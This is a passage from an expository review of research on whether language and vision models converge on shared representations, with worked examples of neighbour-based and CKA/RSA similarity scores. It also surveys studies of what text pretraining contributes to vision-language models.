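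### Counting shared neighbours

To test the hypothesis on real models, Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Each item is an image with its caption. The vision model receives the image, the language model receives the caption, and each model's embeddings determine which k other items are closest. With N for a set of k neighbours, and A and B for the two models, the score over n items is

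$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

The table works through five items with invented neighbours, listed from closest to second closest.

| Item | Language model | Vision model | Shared if k = 1 | Shared if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | lime, tennis ball | tennis ball, lime | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Lime | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, tennis ball | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
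| Tennis ball | lime, lemon | lemon, lime | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Brick | chimney, tennis ball | chimney, lemon | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Chimney | brick, tennis ball | brick, lime | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

With one neighbour, the score is (0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5, or 0.6. With two, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 0.8. Random neighbours would score k/(n − 1) on average, which here is 0.25 for k = 1 and 0.5 for k = 2. Both models place the small round things apart from the brick and the chimney, and the score for k = 2 mostly reflects that. The models differ on whether a lemon is closer to a lime or a tennis ball, and only the score for k = 1 reflects this difference.

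Huh and colleagues set k to 10 and used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest agreement score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

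### From a thousand images to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues argue that 1,024 images are too few to test for more than rough agreement. If a small collection contains only two cars, both models will probably pick the second car as the closest match to the first. In a collection of millions, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they differ, so the measured agreement falls.

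The researchers kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. The table shows the scores for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters.

| Items to search | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 means about one shared neighbour for every 12 queries. That is still thousands of times more than chance, but most of the surviving matches the researchers show are near-duplicate images they missed in their clean-up.

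A larger collection makes the test harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind: two sizes of OpenLLaMA, two sizes of DINOv2, and DINOv2 with CLIP's image encoder. As the Wikipedia collection grew to a million items, these pairs' scores fell by at most half, and the same-family pairs stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 at k = 1. Poor captions don't explain the drop in scores between language and vision models either. With new descriptions of about 500 words, written by Gemini for a million images, the scores were higher but still fell as the collection grew.

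When k was instead set to 1% of the collection, the score between language and vision stayed about the same at every size. In a collection of 15 million items, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, and two models can share many of those just by agreeing on which pictures show cars. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the original experiment had measured this kind of broad agreement.

Whether stronger language models agree more with DINOv2 also depends on k. In the collection of a million items, stronger models no longer agreed more when k was 10, but they did when k was 1% of the items.

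Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 images to see whether newer language models continue the trend. They fitted a straight line to the models from the 2024 study and used it to predict the newer models' scores. They measured its accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the newer models' average score for every model. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the line predicted worse than the average would have, and agreement with DINOv2 appeared to level off. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, R² was 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend partly continued.

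One of their experiments reveals a flaw in the neighbour score. When they increased the number of captions per image from one to 11, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.008. In the language model, a caption's closest neighbours were now other captions of the same picture, which the vision model couldn't match. Measures based on all the distances hardly changed, so the drop came from how the score counts neighbours and doesn't show that the models had become less alike.

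### Broad categories and finer distinctions

To find out what the two kinds of model share, Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with 12 language models on ImageNet photographs and Gemini's captions of them. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares all the pairwise distances, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the main directions in which each model's embeddings vary. For one model, one direction might separate animals from objects, and another might separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones. The linear version of CKA is

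$$\text{CKA} = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \, (u_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The vector $u_i$ lists where every item lies along the first model's i-th direction, and $w_j$ does the same for the second model's j-th direction. Both vectors have length 1. The weights $a_i$ and $b_j$ measure how much the items vary along those directions, scaled so that the squares of each model's weights add up to 1.

Suppose each model has two directions, with variances of 12 and 5. The scaled weights are 12/13 and 5/13. If the first direction is the same in both models and the second directions are unrelated, CKA is (12/13)², or about 0.85, so the mismatch lowers it by only 0.15. RSA is more sensitive to this mismatch because it ranks all the distances and gives small differences in rank as much weight as large divisions between groups.

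The table compares the scores between language and vision models with the scores between pairs of vision models, which Koepke and colleagues treat as a ceiling.

| Measure | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA within each category | 77–85% |

The difference between CKA and RSA suggests that the models agree on the main divisions and disagree on much of the rest. Another experiment supports this. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA had an RSA score of 0.75 when the comparison used only the three strongest directions in each model. Adding the remaining directions lowered the score to 0.55. Those directions were not just noise, because adding them lowered the score between two vision models by only 0.02, and between two language models by even less.

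A language model and a vision model may both put finches close together and far from trucks. But the vision model might group finches in similar poses, while the language model might group finches whose captions mention similar behaviour. Each arrangement can be consistent and useful without matching the other.

Captions leave out details, which could explain some of the disagreement between language models and vision models. But longer captions stopped improving agreement somewhere between 100 and 250 words, when it was still well below the vision ceiling. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information and is largest for fine distinctions.

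The within-category scores in the table don't fit the second part of that conclusion very well. Agreement about photographs in the same category reached 77–85% of the ceiling, while agreement about category averages reached about 84% of the score of the least similar pair of vision models. The results for small k and the effect of adding weaker directions are better evidence of fine disagreement. The loss from adding weaker directions was smaller for category averages (0.05 to 0.08) than for individual photographs (0.10 to 0.25), which suggests that much of the disagreement lies within categories.

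### Calibrated scores and cleaner captions

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Ordinary CKA gives even unrelated embeddings a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wide models look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

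To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the real score s:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.30 with a τ of 0.20 becomes 0.125. A raw score below τ becomes zero.

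The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models on the original Wikipedia images. CKA's correlation with the ranking of language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. They propose that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

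This seems to contradict what Koepke and colleagues found, which was diverging neighbours and a high CKA. But Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases with ability, while the 83–92% figure measures the amount of agreement, already corrected for chance. Their neighbour lists also covered about 1% of the collection, so the remaining agreement was probably about broad categories. And they used the original Wikipedia captions, many of which barely describe what the picture looks like.

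In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor captions had hidden the trend in newer models. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 on samples of 1,024 images, again with k = 10. The table shows how strongly the neighbour score correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy |
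|---|---|
| Short machine-written captions (CC3M) | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Wikipedia captions | 0.46 |
| Detailed captions written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

Better captions made the trend clearer, and they didn't have to be long. With the detailed captions, agreement with DINOv3 also correlated with accuracy on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with accuracy on mathematical problems. Herbst and colleagues suggest that general knowledge and science draw on facts about the world that images also reflect, while arithmetic depends less on such facts.

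This weakens the claim that the trend has stopped, but the two studies used different tests. Koepke and colleagues asked whether newer models follow a line fitted to older ones. Herbst and colleagues calculated a single correlation across old and new models, which could be strong even if the best models had plateaued. Their neighbour lists also covered about 1% of each collection, so the result is little evidence about fine distinctions.

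The study helps show what counts as a high score. On detailed captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3. CLIP's own image and text encoders scored lower, even though OpenAI trained them to match. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. Most of the agreement on the Wikipedia images remained when the researchers reduced each model's embeddings to about 100 dimensions, from as many as 5,120 in the language models.

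### Asking a model to imagine seeing

All these comparisons treat a language model's embedding of a caption as fixed. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tried to change it through the prompt. They gave the text-only Qwen3-32B a caption and asked it to imagine seeing the scene, imagine hearing it, or just continue, with no mention of the senses. The model wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors over the text and all layers. They compared these averages with DINOv2's embeddings of the images, using the neighbour score on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs.

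When the language model continued the caption, its agreement with the vision model DINOv2 rose even without a sensory instruction, and it rose further with an instruction to see. An instruction to hear lowered agreement with DINOv2 but raised it with a model trained on sounds. When the language model only read the prompt, adding a sensory instruction lowered agreement.

One caption contained only the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a sensory instruction, Qwen3 described it as a local delicacy from Thailand, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When instructed to imagine seeing it, Qwen3 described fried rice, an omelette and toppings such as shrimp, and the caption's nearest neighbours became other dishes, as they were for the vision model. Qwen3 had learned what the dish looks like, but the name alone had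 produced geographic associations.

The added details have to fit the picture. Agreement fell when Wang and colleagues removed sensory words from the model's text, and also when they added ten random visual words to each caption.

The effect is less specific to seeing when the model writes more. At 256 tokens, each sensory instruction improved agreement with both the vision and the sound model, compared with the neutral prompt. The researchers point out that sounds such as barking also bring visible things to mind.

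The practical benefit was small. A vision-language model captioned images, and Qwen3-14B answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the captions. The instruction to imagine seeing raised Qwen's overall score from 64.8% to 67.1%. The imagined details can only be typical ones, so they can help a model recognise that a dish contains rice, but not determine how many shrimp are on the plate in a particular photograph.

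### Matching the two spaces without pairs

If language and vision models arranged categories in exactly the same way, someone could match words to photographs without being told which belong together. They could compare the distances between categories in each model and choose the pairing that makes those distances most alike.

The four items in the earlier RSA example show how this can go wrong. In the language model, lemon and lime were 1 apart, and the tennis ball was 7 from each. In the vision model, lemon and lime were 3 apart, lemon and tennis ball 2, and lime and tennis ball 4. The brick was 9 from everything in both. There are 24 ways to match the four words to the four photographs. For the correct match, the squared differences between the two models' distances add up to 4 + 25 + 9 = 38. Swapping the photographs of the lime and the tennis ball gives 1 + 16 + 9 = 26, so the method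 would rank this wrong match above the correct one, although it would still identify the brick.

*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) was the first feasibility study of such matching with existing vision and language models. Using four datasets, the researchers found many sets of items that they could match without any image-text pairs. They also built an image classifier this way, with accuracy well above trivial. Their method includes a way to find sets that are very likely to match well, so the successes don't show that an arbitrary set would work. Koepke and colleagues add that the experiments used collections with about a hundred categories, such as CIFAR-100, and argue that the results do not extend to ordinary images and captions. Matching a hundred well-separated categories mainly requires the models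 to have a similar broad structure.

### The case that no linear map exists

Researchers who have paired images and text can look for a map from one space to the other. A linear map multiplies every vector by the same matrix, as LLaVA's connector does. A rotation is a linear map that leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so it can match the two spaces perfectly only if they already have the same shape.

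Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that language and vision can't be aligned by a linear map at any scale. They start from a theorem. Let $v_i$ be the vectors for a set of concepts in one model and $w_i$ the vectors for the same concepts in another. A linear map that sends every $v_i$ to $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

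$$\sum_i a_i v_i = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad \sum_i a_i w_i = 0$$

If "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, for example, the same must be true in the second.

Researchers compared how language models and vision models organise concepts using 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. For the vision models, they represented each concept by the average of the model's embeddings of several images. They then checked whether queen − king + man landed near woman. The right answer was among the ten closest concepts more than 75% of the time in every text model and less than 45% of the time in every vision model.

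They also compared similarities directly. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in the text model, while their photographs scored −0.06 in the vision model. Over a large set of captioned photographs, the typical difference between a text model's similarities and a vision model's was about 0.17, compared with 0.05 between two text models and 0.07 between two vision models. Each same-modality pair was two sizes of one model, so the 0.05 and 0.07 are probably a little low.

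Both results show that the spaces have different shapes, which rules out an exact rotation but not every linear map. The theorem concerns exact equalities, and the analogies are only approximate even in text models. An exact linear map always exists when no starting vector is a weighted sum of the others, and the 746 concepts in the test can easily meet this condition if each vector has a thousand entries. The failure of text analogies in vision models would also block only a map from language to vision, while LLaVA's connector maps vision to language.

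An exact map may have only memorised the concepts used to build it, so a better test is whether it works for new ones. Gideoni and colleagues trained a LLaVA model with a vision encoder that had learned only to classify images, and left concepts such as pizza and umbrella out of the image-text training. The language model had been trained on text about these things, and the vision encoder could recognise them. Yet the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test photographs, compared with 87.3% when the image-text training included them. ShareLock did better on unseen categories, but it chose from a list of names, which is easier than producing the right name unprompted.

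The claim about scale rests on argument rather than measurement. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the mismatch comes from the data, because a caption describing a picture as "green" omits the shade, and no model can recover it from those words. They accept that partial alignment is likely, and in their results the vision models' accuracy on analogies rose slightly with size.

### Approximate agreement up to a rotation

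Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that a rotation works surprisingly well if one compares something other than embeddings of images and captions. For each word, they found the direction in which a small change to a model's internal vectors most increases its tendency to produce that word. With $u_t$ for the vector that the model uses to score word t at its output, and $J$ for the average effect of a change at the chosen layer on the final layer, that direction is

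$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

Researchers fitted a single rotation between two models' directions using some words, then tested it on others. In one test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in the text-only Llama 3.1-8B, rotated it into the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B and added it to the internal vectors of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL then answered that the picture showed an elephant. When they changed only one half of a picture of two dogs, the model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests.

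Qwen3-VL had already learned from images and text together, so the more relevant test used 19 vision networks trained only to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Murphy and Brostow paired each network with 23 language models and tested 120 categories that they had not used to fit the rotation. Adding a language model's rotated direction for a category multiplied the network's relative odds of choosing it by about 20 on average. A rotation based on shuffled words had almost no effect. The method also worked from vision network to language model.

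In both directions of transfer, the rotation achieved 84–85% of the effect of the best linear map found. But it achieved only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction for the same category, and the best linear map did little better. In the vision networks, about two-thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Much of the transferred effect was therefore broad, as in the neighbour experiments.

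DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without category labels, showed no such agreement. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a model's directions match in this way only if it is trained to produce meaningful outputs, such as words or categories. The ImageNet networks received no text, but people had chosen the categories and labelled the photographs, which could account for some of the agreement with language.

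### When separately trained models must agree

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, separately trained models must learn embeddings that match up to a rotation. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns from pairs of inputs. Training brings the embeddings of each pair together, while a second requirement stops the model from giving every input the same embedding.

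Let z be a state of the world, $g_m$ the process that turns it into an image or a text, and $f_m$ the encoder for that kind of data. The theorem states that

$$f_m(g_m(z)) = Q_m \, h(z)$$

where $h$ is a single embedding of the world and each $Q_m$ is a rotation. The proof is short. If the image pairs and the text pairs connect the same states of the world, then the two training problems become identical once they are written in terms of z. Identical problems have the same solutions.

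The theorem needs three main assumptions. Each image or text must fully determine the state it came from, the training pairs must connect the same states in both kinds of data, and the best solution must be unique apart from rotations. The models must also reach that solution.

A model can also use part of its embedding for things that have no counterpart in the other kind of data, such as camera angle or choice of words. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the average squared error between two encoders' k-dimensional embeddings, after the best rotation, is at least 2k(1 − ρ). Here ρ is the share of the embedding that depends on the scene, taken from the encoder where that share is smaller. If k is 100 and ρ is 0.8, the error is at least 40, compared with 200 for unrelated embeddings.

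To avoid this, they recommend pairs that are two separate observations of one scene, such as captions by two people, which share the scene but not the wording. A language model that predicts the next token in effect learns from pairs made of the beginning and the continuation of one document, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. This may be why language models need so much text to resemble vision models.

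Their experiments support the recommendation. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, a text encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of web images, scored 0.184 with DINOv2. Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 660 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. Training on the recommended pairs took 21.6 million samples to match the result of next-token prediction on 900 million samples from the same texts. On a recent benchmark for matching images and text without pairs, the encoder's top five choices out of 100 categories included the right one 64% of the time, compared with at most 56% for language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

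The small encoder received no images, but its training required knowing which texts describe the same scene, and ordinary text lacks that information. The score of 0.184 also means that fewer than two out of ten neighbours were shared, on the test that mainly measures broad agreement.

### Why these results can all hold

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem assumes that a caption determines the whole scene, while Gideoni and colleagues' case against a linear map starts from the fact that real captions don't. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that today's models agree exactly. When the training pairs differ between images and text, Balestriero and LeCun prove an upper limit on how far apart the embeddings can be, and that limit grows with the difference between the pairs.

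The other results don't require exact agreement. Murphy and Brostow count a rotation as successful when it moves a model's output in the right direction, even at about a fifth of full strength. Schnaus and colleagues need only enough shared structure to make the correct pairing better than the alternatives. Two models can meet both standards and still disagree about which two finches are most alike.

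The argument that the gap will persist at any scale is also stronger for individual images than for categories. A language model learns about limes from many texts, which together can describe their colour far more precisely than any one caption does. Missing detail in single captions therefore doesn't prove that language and vision models must always organise categories differently.

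## What text training contributes once a model receives images

Even a partial resemblance between language models and vision models can be useful when engineers join the two. In systems such as LLaVA, training the small projector that connects the vision encoder to the language model takes far less data than training the language model did, so the language model seems to have already learned from text some of what it needs to interpret images.

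Text training might give a model knowledge of how things look, facts about the world, skill at reasoning, or just the ability to understand a question. It is hard to say which of these it contributes once the model receives images.

### One matrix between two frozen models

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) kept an image encoder and the text-only language model GPT-J frozen. They used captioned images to train only a matrix that mapped the encoder's vectors to GPT-J's. The researchers reasoned that GPT-J could describe images this way only if its vectors were organised somewhat like the encoder's.

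The table compares encoders trained with different amounts of language. It shows each system's CIDEr score for captions and how often those captions named the right animal in 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Image encoder | What it learned from | Caption score | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Images with category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
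| BEIT | Images alone | 22.3 | 13% |
| Untrained NF-ResNet50 | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% |

BEIT is the most informative case because it learned by filling in hidden parts of images and never received a caption or label. GPT-J still wrote much better captions with BEIT than with the untrained network. Its errors with BEIT were also fairly sensible, as the animal it most often named by mistake shared an average of 62% of the right animal's listed features, such as stripes or claws, compared with 59% for CLIP. Part of that overlap is chance, since any two animals share some features, but the result fits the broad agreement found in the neighbour experiments.

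BEIT's trouble with exact names came at least partly from the encoder. Linear probes generally recovered less fine-grained information from its vectors than from those of CLIP or NF-ResNet50. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained on labelled images, the caption score rose to 51.0, almost as high as CLIP's.

A linear map is simple in form, but the one for CLIP contains about 12.6 million numbers, which the researchers fitted using about three million captioned images. GPT-J could also add plausible details of its own, such as a sandcastle after recognising a beach. The system was much less useful for answering questions. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 37.0% with no image, 40.3% with CLIP's vectors and 31.7% with BEIT's.

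### Training on sixteen kinds of text

To find out which text helps, researchers have to control the language model's training text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and ran more than 100 controlled experiments with them. The training text came from 16 sources, including code, mathematics, literature, law, food and general web pages.

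In most experiments, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of text. They then attached a frozen vision encoder, trained a projector on a million captioned images, and fine-tuned the result on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of them with images. They used the same visual training each time, in the same order, so differences in the final scores should come from the text or from chance.

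The models answered visual questions from 16 collections, which fall into four groups. General questions are mostly about everyday photographs. Knowledge questions require science or mathematics, and text-and-chart questions require reading text or charts in the image. Vision-centric questions test skills such as counting and judging depth.

More training text and larger models generally raised scores. Scores on reading text and charts depended more on model size than on the amount of training text. On vision-centric questions, smaller models soon stopped benefiting from extra training text, while the largest kept improving.

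Among models that each learned from a single source of text, the best vision-centric scores came from those trained on text heavy in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text with many descriptions of visible things, such as writing about art and food.

Han and colleagues then used a language model to label passages as reasoning text, visual text, both or neither, so they could vary the share of each. Scores rose as reasoning text increased to about 75% of the mix. A small amount of visual text helped, but adding more soon made little difference. Of the 30 mixtures they tested, the one with about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text had the best average score. The table shows some of these mixtures.

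| Visual text | 50% reasoning | 60% reasoning | 70% reasoning | 80% reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.7 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| 10% | 31.3 | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.4 |
| 15% | 31.8 | 32.7 | 32.6 | 32.2 |

All 30 averages fall between 30.7 and 32.7, and the researchers used a single random seed, so they could not measure how much a score would change if they repeated the training. The winning mixture's 0.1-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that it is the best. The evidence that some visual text helps is stronger, because raising its share from 5% to 15% improved the average at all eight levels of reasoning text, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

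The largest test used two models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens. One was trained on a mix chosen for language tasks, with about 33% reasoning text and 22% visual text. The other was trained on a balanced mix, with 52% reasoning text and 15% visual text.

| Text mix | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for language | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
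| Balanced | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |

The balanced model did better on visual questions despite being trained on less visual text. It was also better at predicting text and slightly better on language tests, so part of its advantage may come from being a better language model in general.

### Are perception and reasoning separate?

Han and colleagues conclude that the visual prior has at least two parts. In their account, a reasoning prior comes from code, mathematics and science, and a perception prior comes from broad and varied text.

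Part of the researchers' evidence comes from correlations between scores across 105 models. General and text-and-chart scores, which they treat as mainly measuring perception, had a correlation of 0.37. Knowledge and vision-centric scores, which they treat as mainly measuring reasoning, had a correlation of 0.33. Correlations between the two groups were close to zero or slightly negative.

These correlations only weakly support two separate priors. A correlation of 0.37 means a model's rank on general questions accounts for only about 14% of the variation in its rank on text and charts. Four loosely related abilities would fit the data nearly as well as two. Random variation in training also pushes correlations towards zero, especially when the models' scores differ by only a point or two, so a weak correlation doesn't show that two abilities are independent.

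The researchers also removed parts of the visual training data. Removing perception examples mainly hurt general and text-and-chart scores, while removing reasoning examples had smaller effects. They take this as a sign that perception depends more on visual training than reasoning does. But the full dataset had 1.8 million perception examples and 0.6 million reasoning examples, so removing the perception examples also took away three times as much data.

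Their tests with different vision encoders look more persuasive. They repeated the experiment with two more encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, neither of which learned from text. With all three encoders, more reasoning text raised scores on the reasoning-heavy questions, but the perception scores followed no common pattern.

But the gains would also be the same with every encoder if the models answered many of these questions without using the image. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, by Brown and colleagues, reports a measurement that makes this a serious possibility. They trained a model on text alone, then fine-tuned and tested it on visual questions with every image blanked out. The table compares it with a model of the same size trained on both text and images.

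| Type of question | Text-trained model, blank images | Image-trained model, real images |
|---|---|---|
| General | 33.4 | 55.2 |
| Knowledge | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Text and charts | 3.7 | 37.0 |
| Vision-centric | 43.5 | 45.6 |

Images raised scores substantially on the perception-heavy groups but by less than five points on each of the reasoning-heavy ones. The knowledge questions come from the same four collections that Han and colleagues used. Their balanced 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.0 on these questions with real images, while a much smaller model scored 31.3 with blank images. The comparison is rough because the studies differed in their fine-tuning and in some of their vision-centric collections. Still, better reasoning from text could raise these scores without improving how a model uses an image.

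The 7-billion-parameter models don't show the expected pattern either. The balanced mix, which had much more reasoning text, raised scores by 2.7 points on general questions, 2.1 on text and charts, 0.7 on knowledge and 0.3 on vision-centric questions. If reasoning text mainly strengthened a separate reasoning prior, the gains should have been larger on knowledge and vision-centric questions than on the other two groups, though this is only one pair of models.

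Han and colleagues also had models explain their answers to visual questions. As code-based reasoning text rose from 0% to 100% of the mix, the share of explanations that another language model judged logically sound rose from 4.5% to only 9.5%. The explanations also became more than six times as long, though the researchers acknowledge that this may just reflect the style of the training text.

### Small objects and varied text

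The evidence for a perception prior comes partly from MLE-Bench, which Han and colleagues built to require little reasoning. Each of its 1,861 images has a question about which of four objects is present. They sorted the questions by how much of the image the correct object covers: up to 30%, 30% to 60%, or over 60%.

Among the models trained on a single source, the one trained on general web pages scored highest overall. It led clearly on small and medium objects but by much less on large ones. The researchers suggest that varied text mentions many minor things that more specialised text leaves out, which could make a model more sensitive to them in images.

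A simpler explanation is that the web-trained model had learned more of the words in the answers. A model trained only on legal text may have learned little about what a fireplace is, whatever its size in the picture. This alone would not explain why the lead shrank for large objects, although a large object may be easier to identify from the rest of the scene or by ruling out the other options. The "small" category also includes objects that cover a quarter of the image, which are easy to see.

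### Practising on visual questions without images

Han and colleagues also tried an unusual first step called blind visual instruction tuning. They trained a model on the text of visual questions and answers without the images, then gave it the normal training with images. They intended the model to learn the format of the task first, so that the later training could focus on the images.

This training raised the average score of both 7-billion-parameter models by 0.9 points. Knowledge scores rose by about two points, while text-and-chart scores fell by 0.7 for one model and 1.0 for the other. Learning the format should have helped with charts too, so the pattern suggests the models had become better at answering from the question alone. The researchers describe the gain as partly a shortcut and advise against making the method standard, because it rewards models for answering when the image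 is missing. Such training could make mirages more common.

### Text first, or text and images together

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up with the same first author, supports the idea that text training helps prepare a model for images, but not that a long period of text before the first image is ideal.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the amount of visual training fixed and added up to four times as much text. Scores rose in all four groups of visual questions. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since a model trained on very little text will have trouble understanding the questions.

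They then fixed the total at a trillion tokens and varied how much text came before the first image, from none to 800 billion tokens. Models that started on images later had lower general, text-and-chart and vision-centric scores. But they also received fewer images, because the text-only phase used more of the fixed total.

Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same number of image-text examples. The model that received images from the first step averaged 42.5 on visual questions, while the one that first received them a quarter of the way through training averaged 35.0. Waiting until halfway or three quarters of the way through gave about the same result (35.1 and 34.4). The harm therefore came mostly from leaving images out of the first quarter of training. Text scores stayed about the same or improved slightly.

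*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* looked for a cause of the lower scores by comparing five models trained on different amounts of text before identical training with images. After more text-only training, the layers reserved for images produced weaker signals, and the models gave less attention to the image when writing about it. The paper calls this "vision laziness". A model that already predicts captions well from the preceding words has less to gain from the image. Ahmed and colleagues explain mirages in a similar way. The changes occur together, but the measurements do not show that reduced attention causes the lower scores.

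### Text-trained layers as image processors

Some researchers have gone further and used parts of a language model to process images directly. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers* (2023), Pang, Xie and colleagues took one block of layers from the text-only model LLaMA, froze it and added it to the end of a vision network. They put a trainable linear layer on each side of the block to match the vector sizes, then trained everything except the block on ImageNet.

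Adding a LLaMA block raised accuracy from 80.1% to 80.7% in one network and from 80.6% to 81.7% in a larger one. A version of the first network with the added linear layers but no LLaMA block scored 80.4%, so about half of that network's small gain came from the extra trainable parameters. Same-sized blocks from different depths of the language model gave different results, which suggests that what the block had learned also mattered.

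Pang and colleagues propose that the frozen block works as a filter that strengthens the most informative parts of an image. Adding the block made the network's strongest activity match the outline of the main object more closely. The block could have this effect without containing any information about how objects look, because the rest of the network learned from labelled photographs and could adapt its output to whatever the block did well.

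The range of tasks that benefit also suggests that text training contributes general computation. The same method slightly improved predictions of where vehicles would move, which were based only on their past paths and the positions of traffic lanes. Knowing the typical colors of objects doesn't help with this task. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* cites earlier work in which language-trained layers transferred to protein folding as well as image recognition.

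In *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, Verma and Pilanci (2025) replaced almost the whole vision network with GPT-2. They cut each image into patches, turned the patches into vectors with a trained linear layer, and passed these vectors through GPT-2 in place of words. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters trained in the main experiment | Correct |
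|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, frozen | Input and output layers only | 72.1% |
| Small GPT-2, lightly adapted | 0.64 million | 76.6% |
| Medium GPT-2, lightly adapted | 1.4 million | 78.4% |
| Vision network trained from scratch | 86 million | 80.1% |

GPT-2 came close to the vision network with far fewer trained parameters, but it needed labelled images to learn how to turn patches into useful vectors and how to connect the results with categories. It therefore did not learn to see "just by reading", the phrase used in the title. The comparison does not include a frozen GPT-2 with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the 72.1% depends on text training. Verma and Pilanci used the same method to classify sounds, which again suggests that the layers perform operations useful for many kinds of data.

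Reusing text-trained layers does not always help. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports that a vision encoder that started from the language model Qwen3-0.6B did not learn better image representations than one trained from scratch on the same billion examples. The researchers think the language model was already good at predicting captions and so had less need to learn from the images, which resembles the problem with late starts.

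### Parameters reserved for vision

If text-trained layers could process images well on their own, a vision-language model might not need a vision encoder. The main experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* tested what an encoder contributes. Brown and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same text and image sources, using the same total compute. The table shows results for models built around a 1.7-billion-parameter network.

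| Where the model processes images | Average on visual questions | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vision encoder | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| Shared layers only | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| Shared layers only, with a wider network | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| Shared layers only, with a deeper network | 38.7 | 26.3 |
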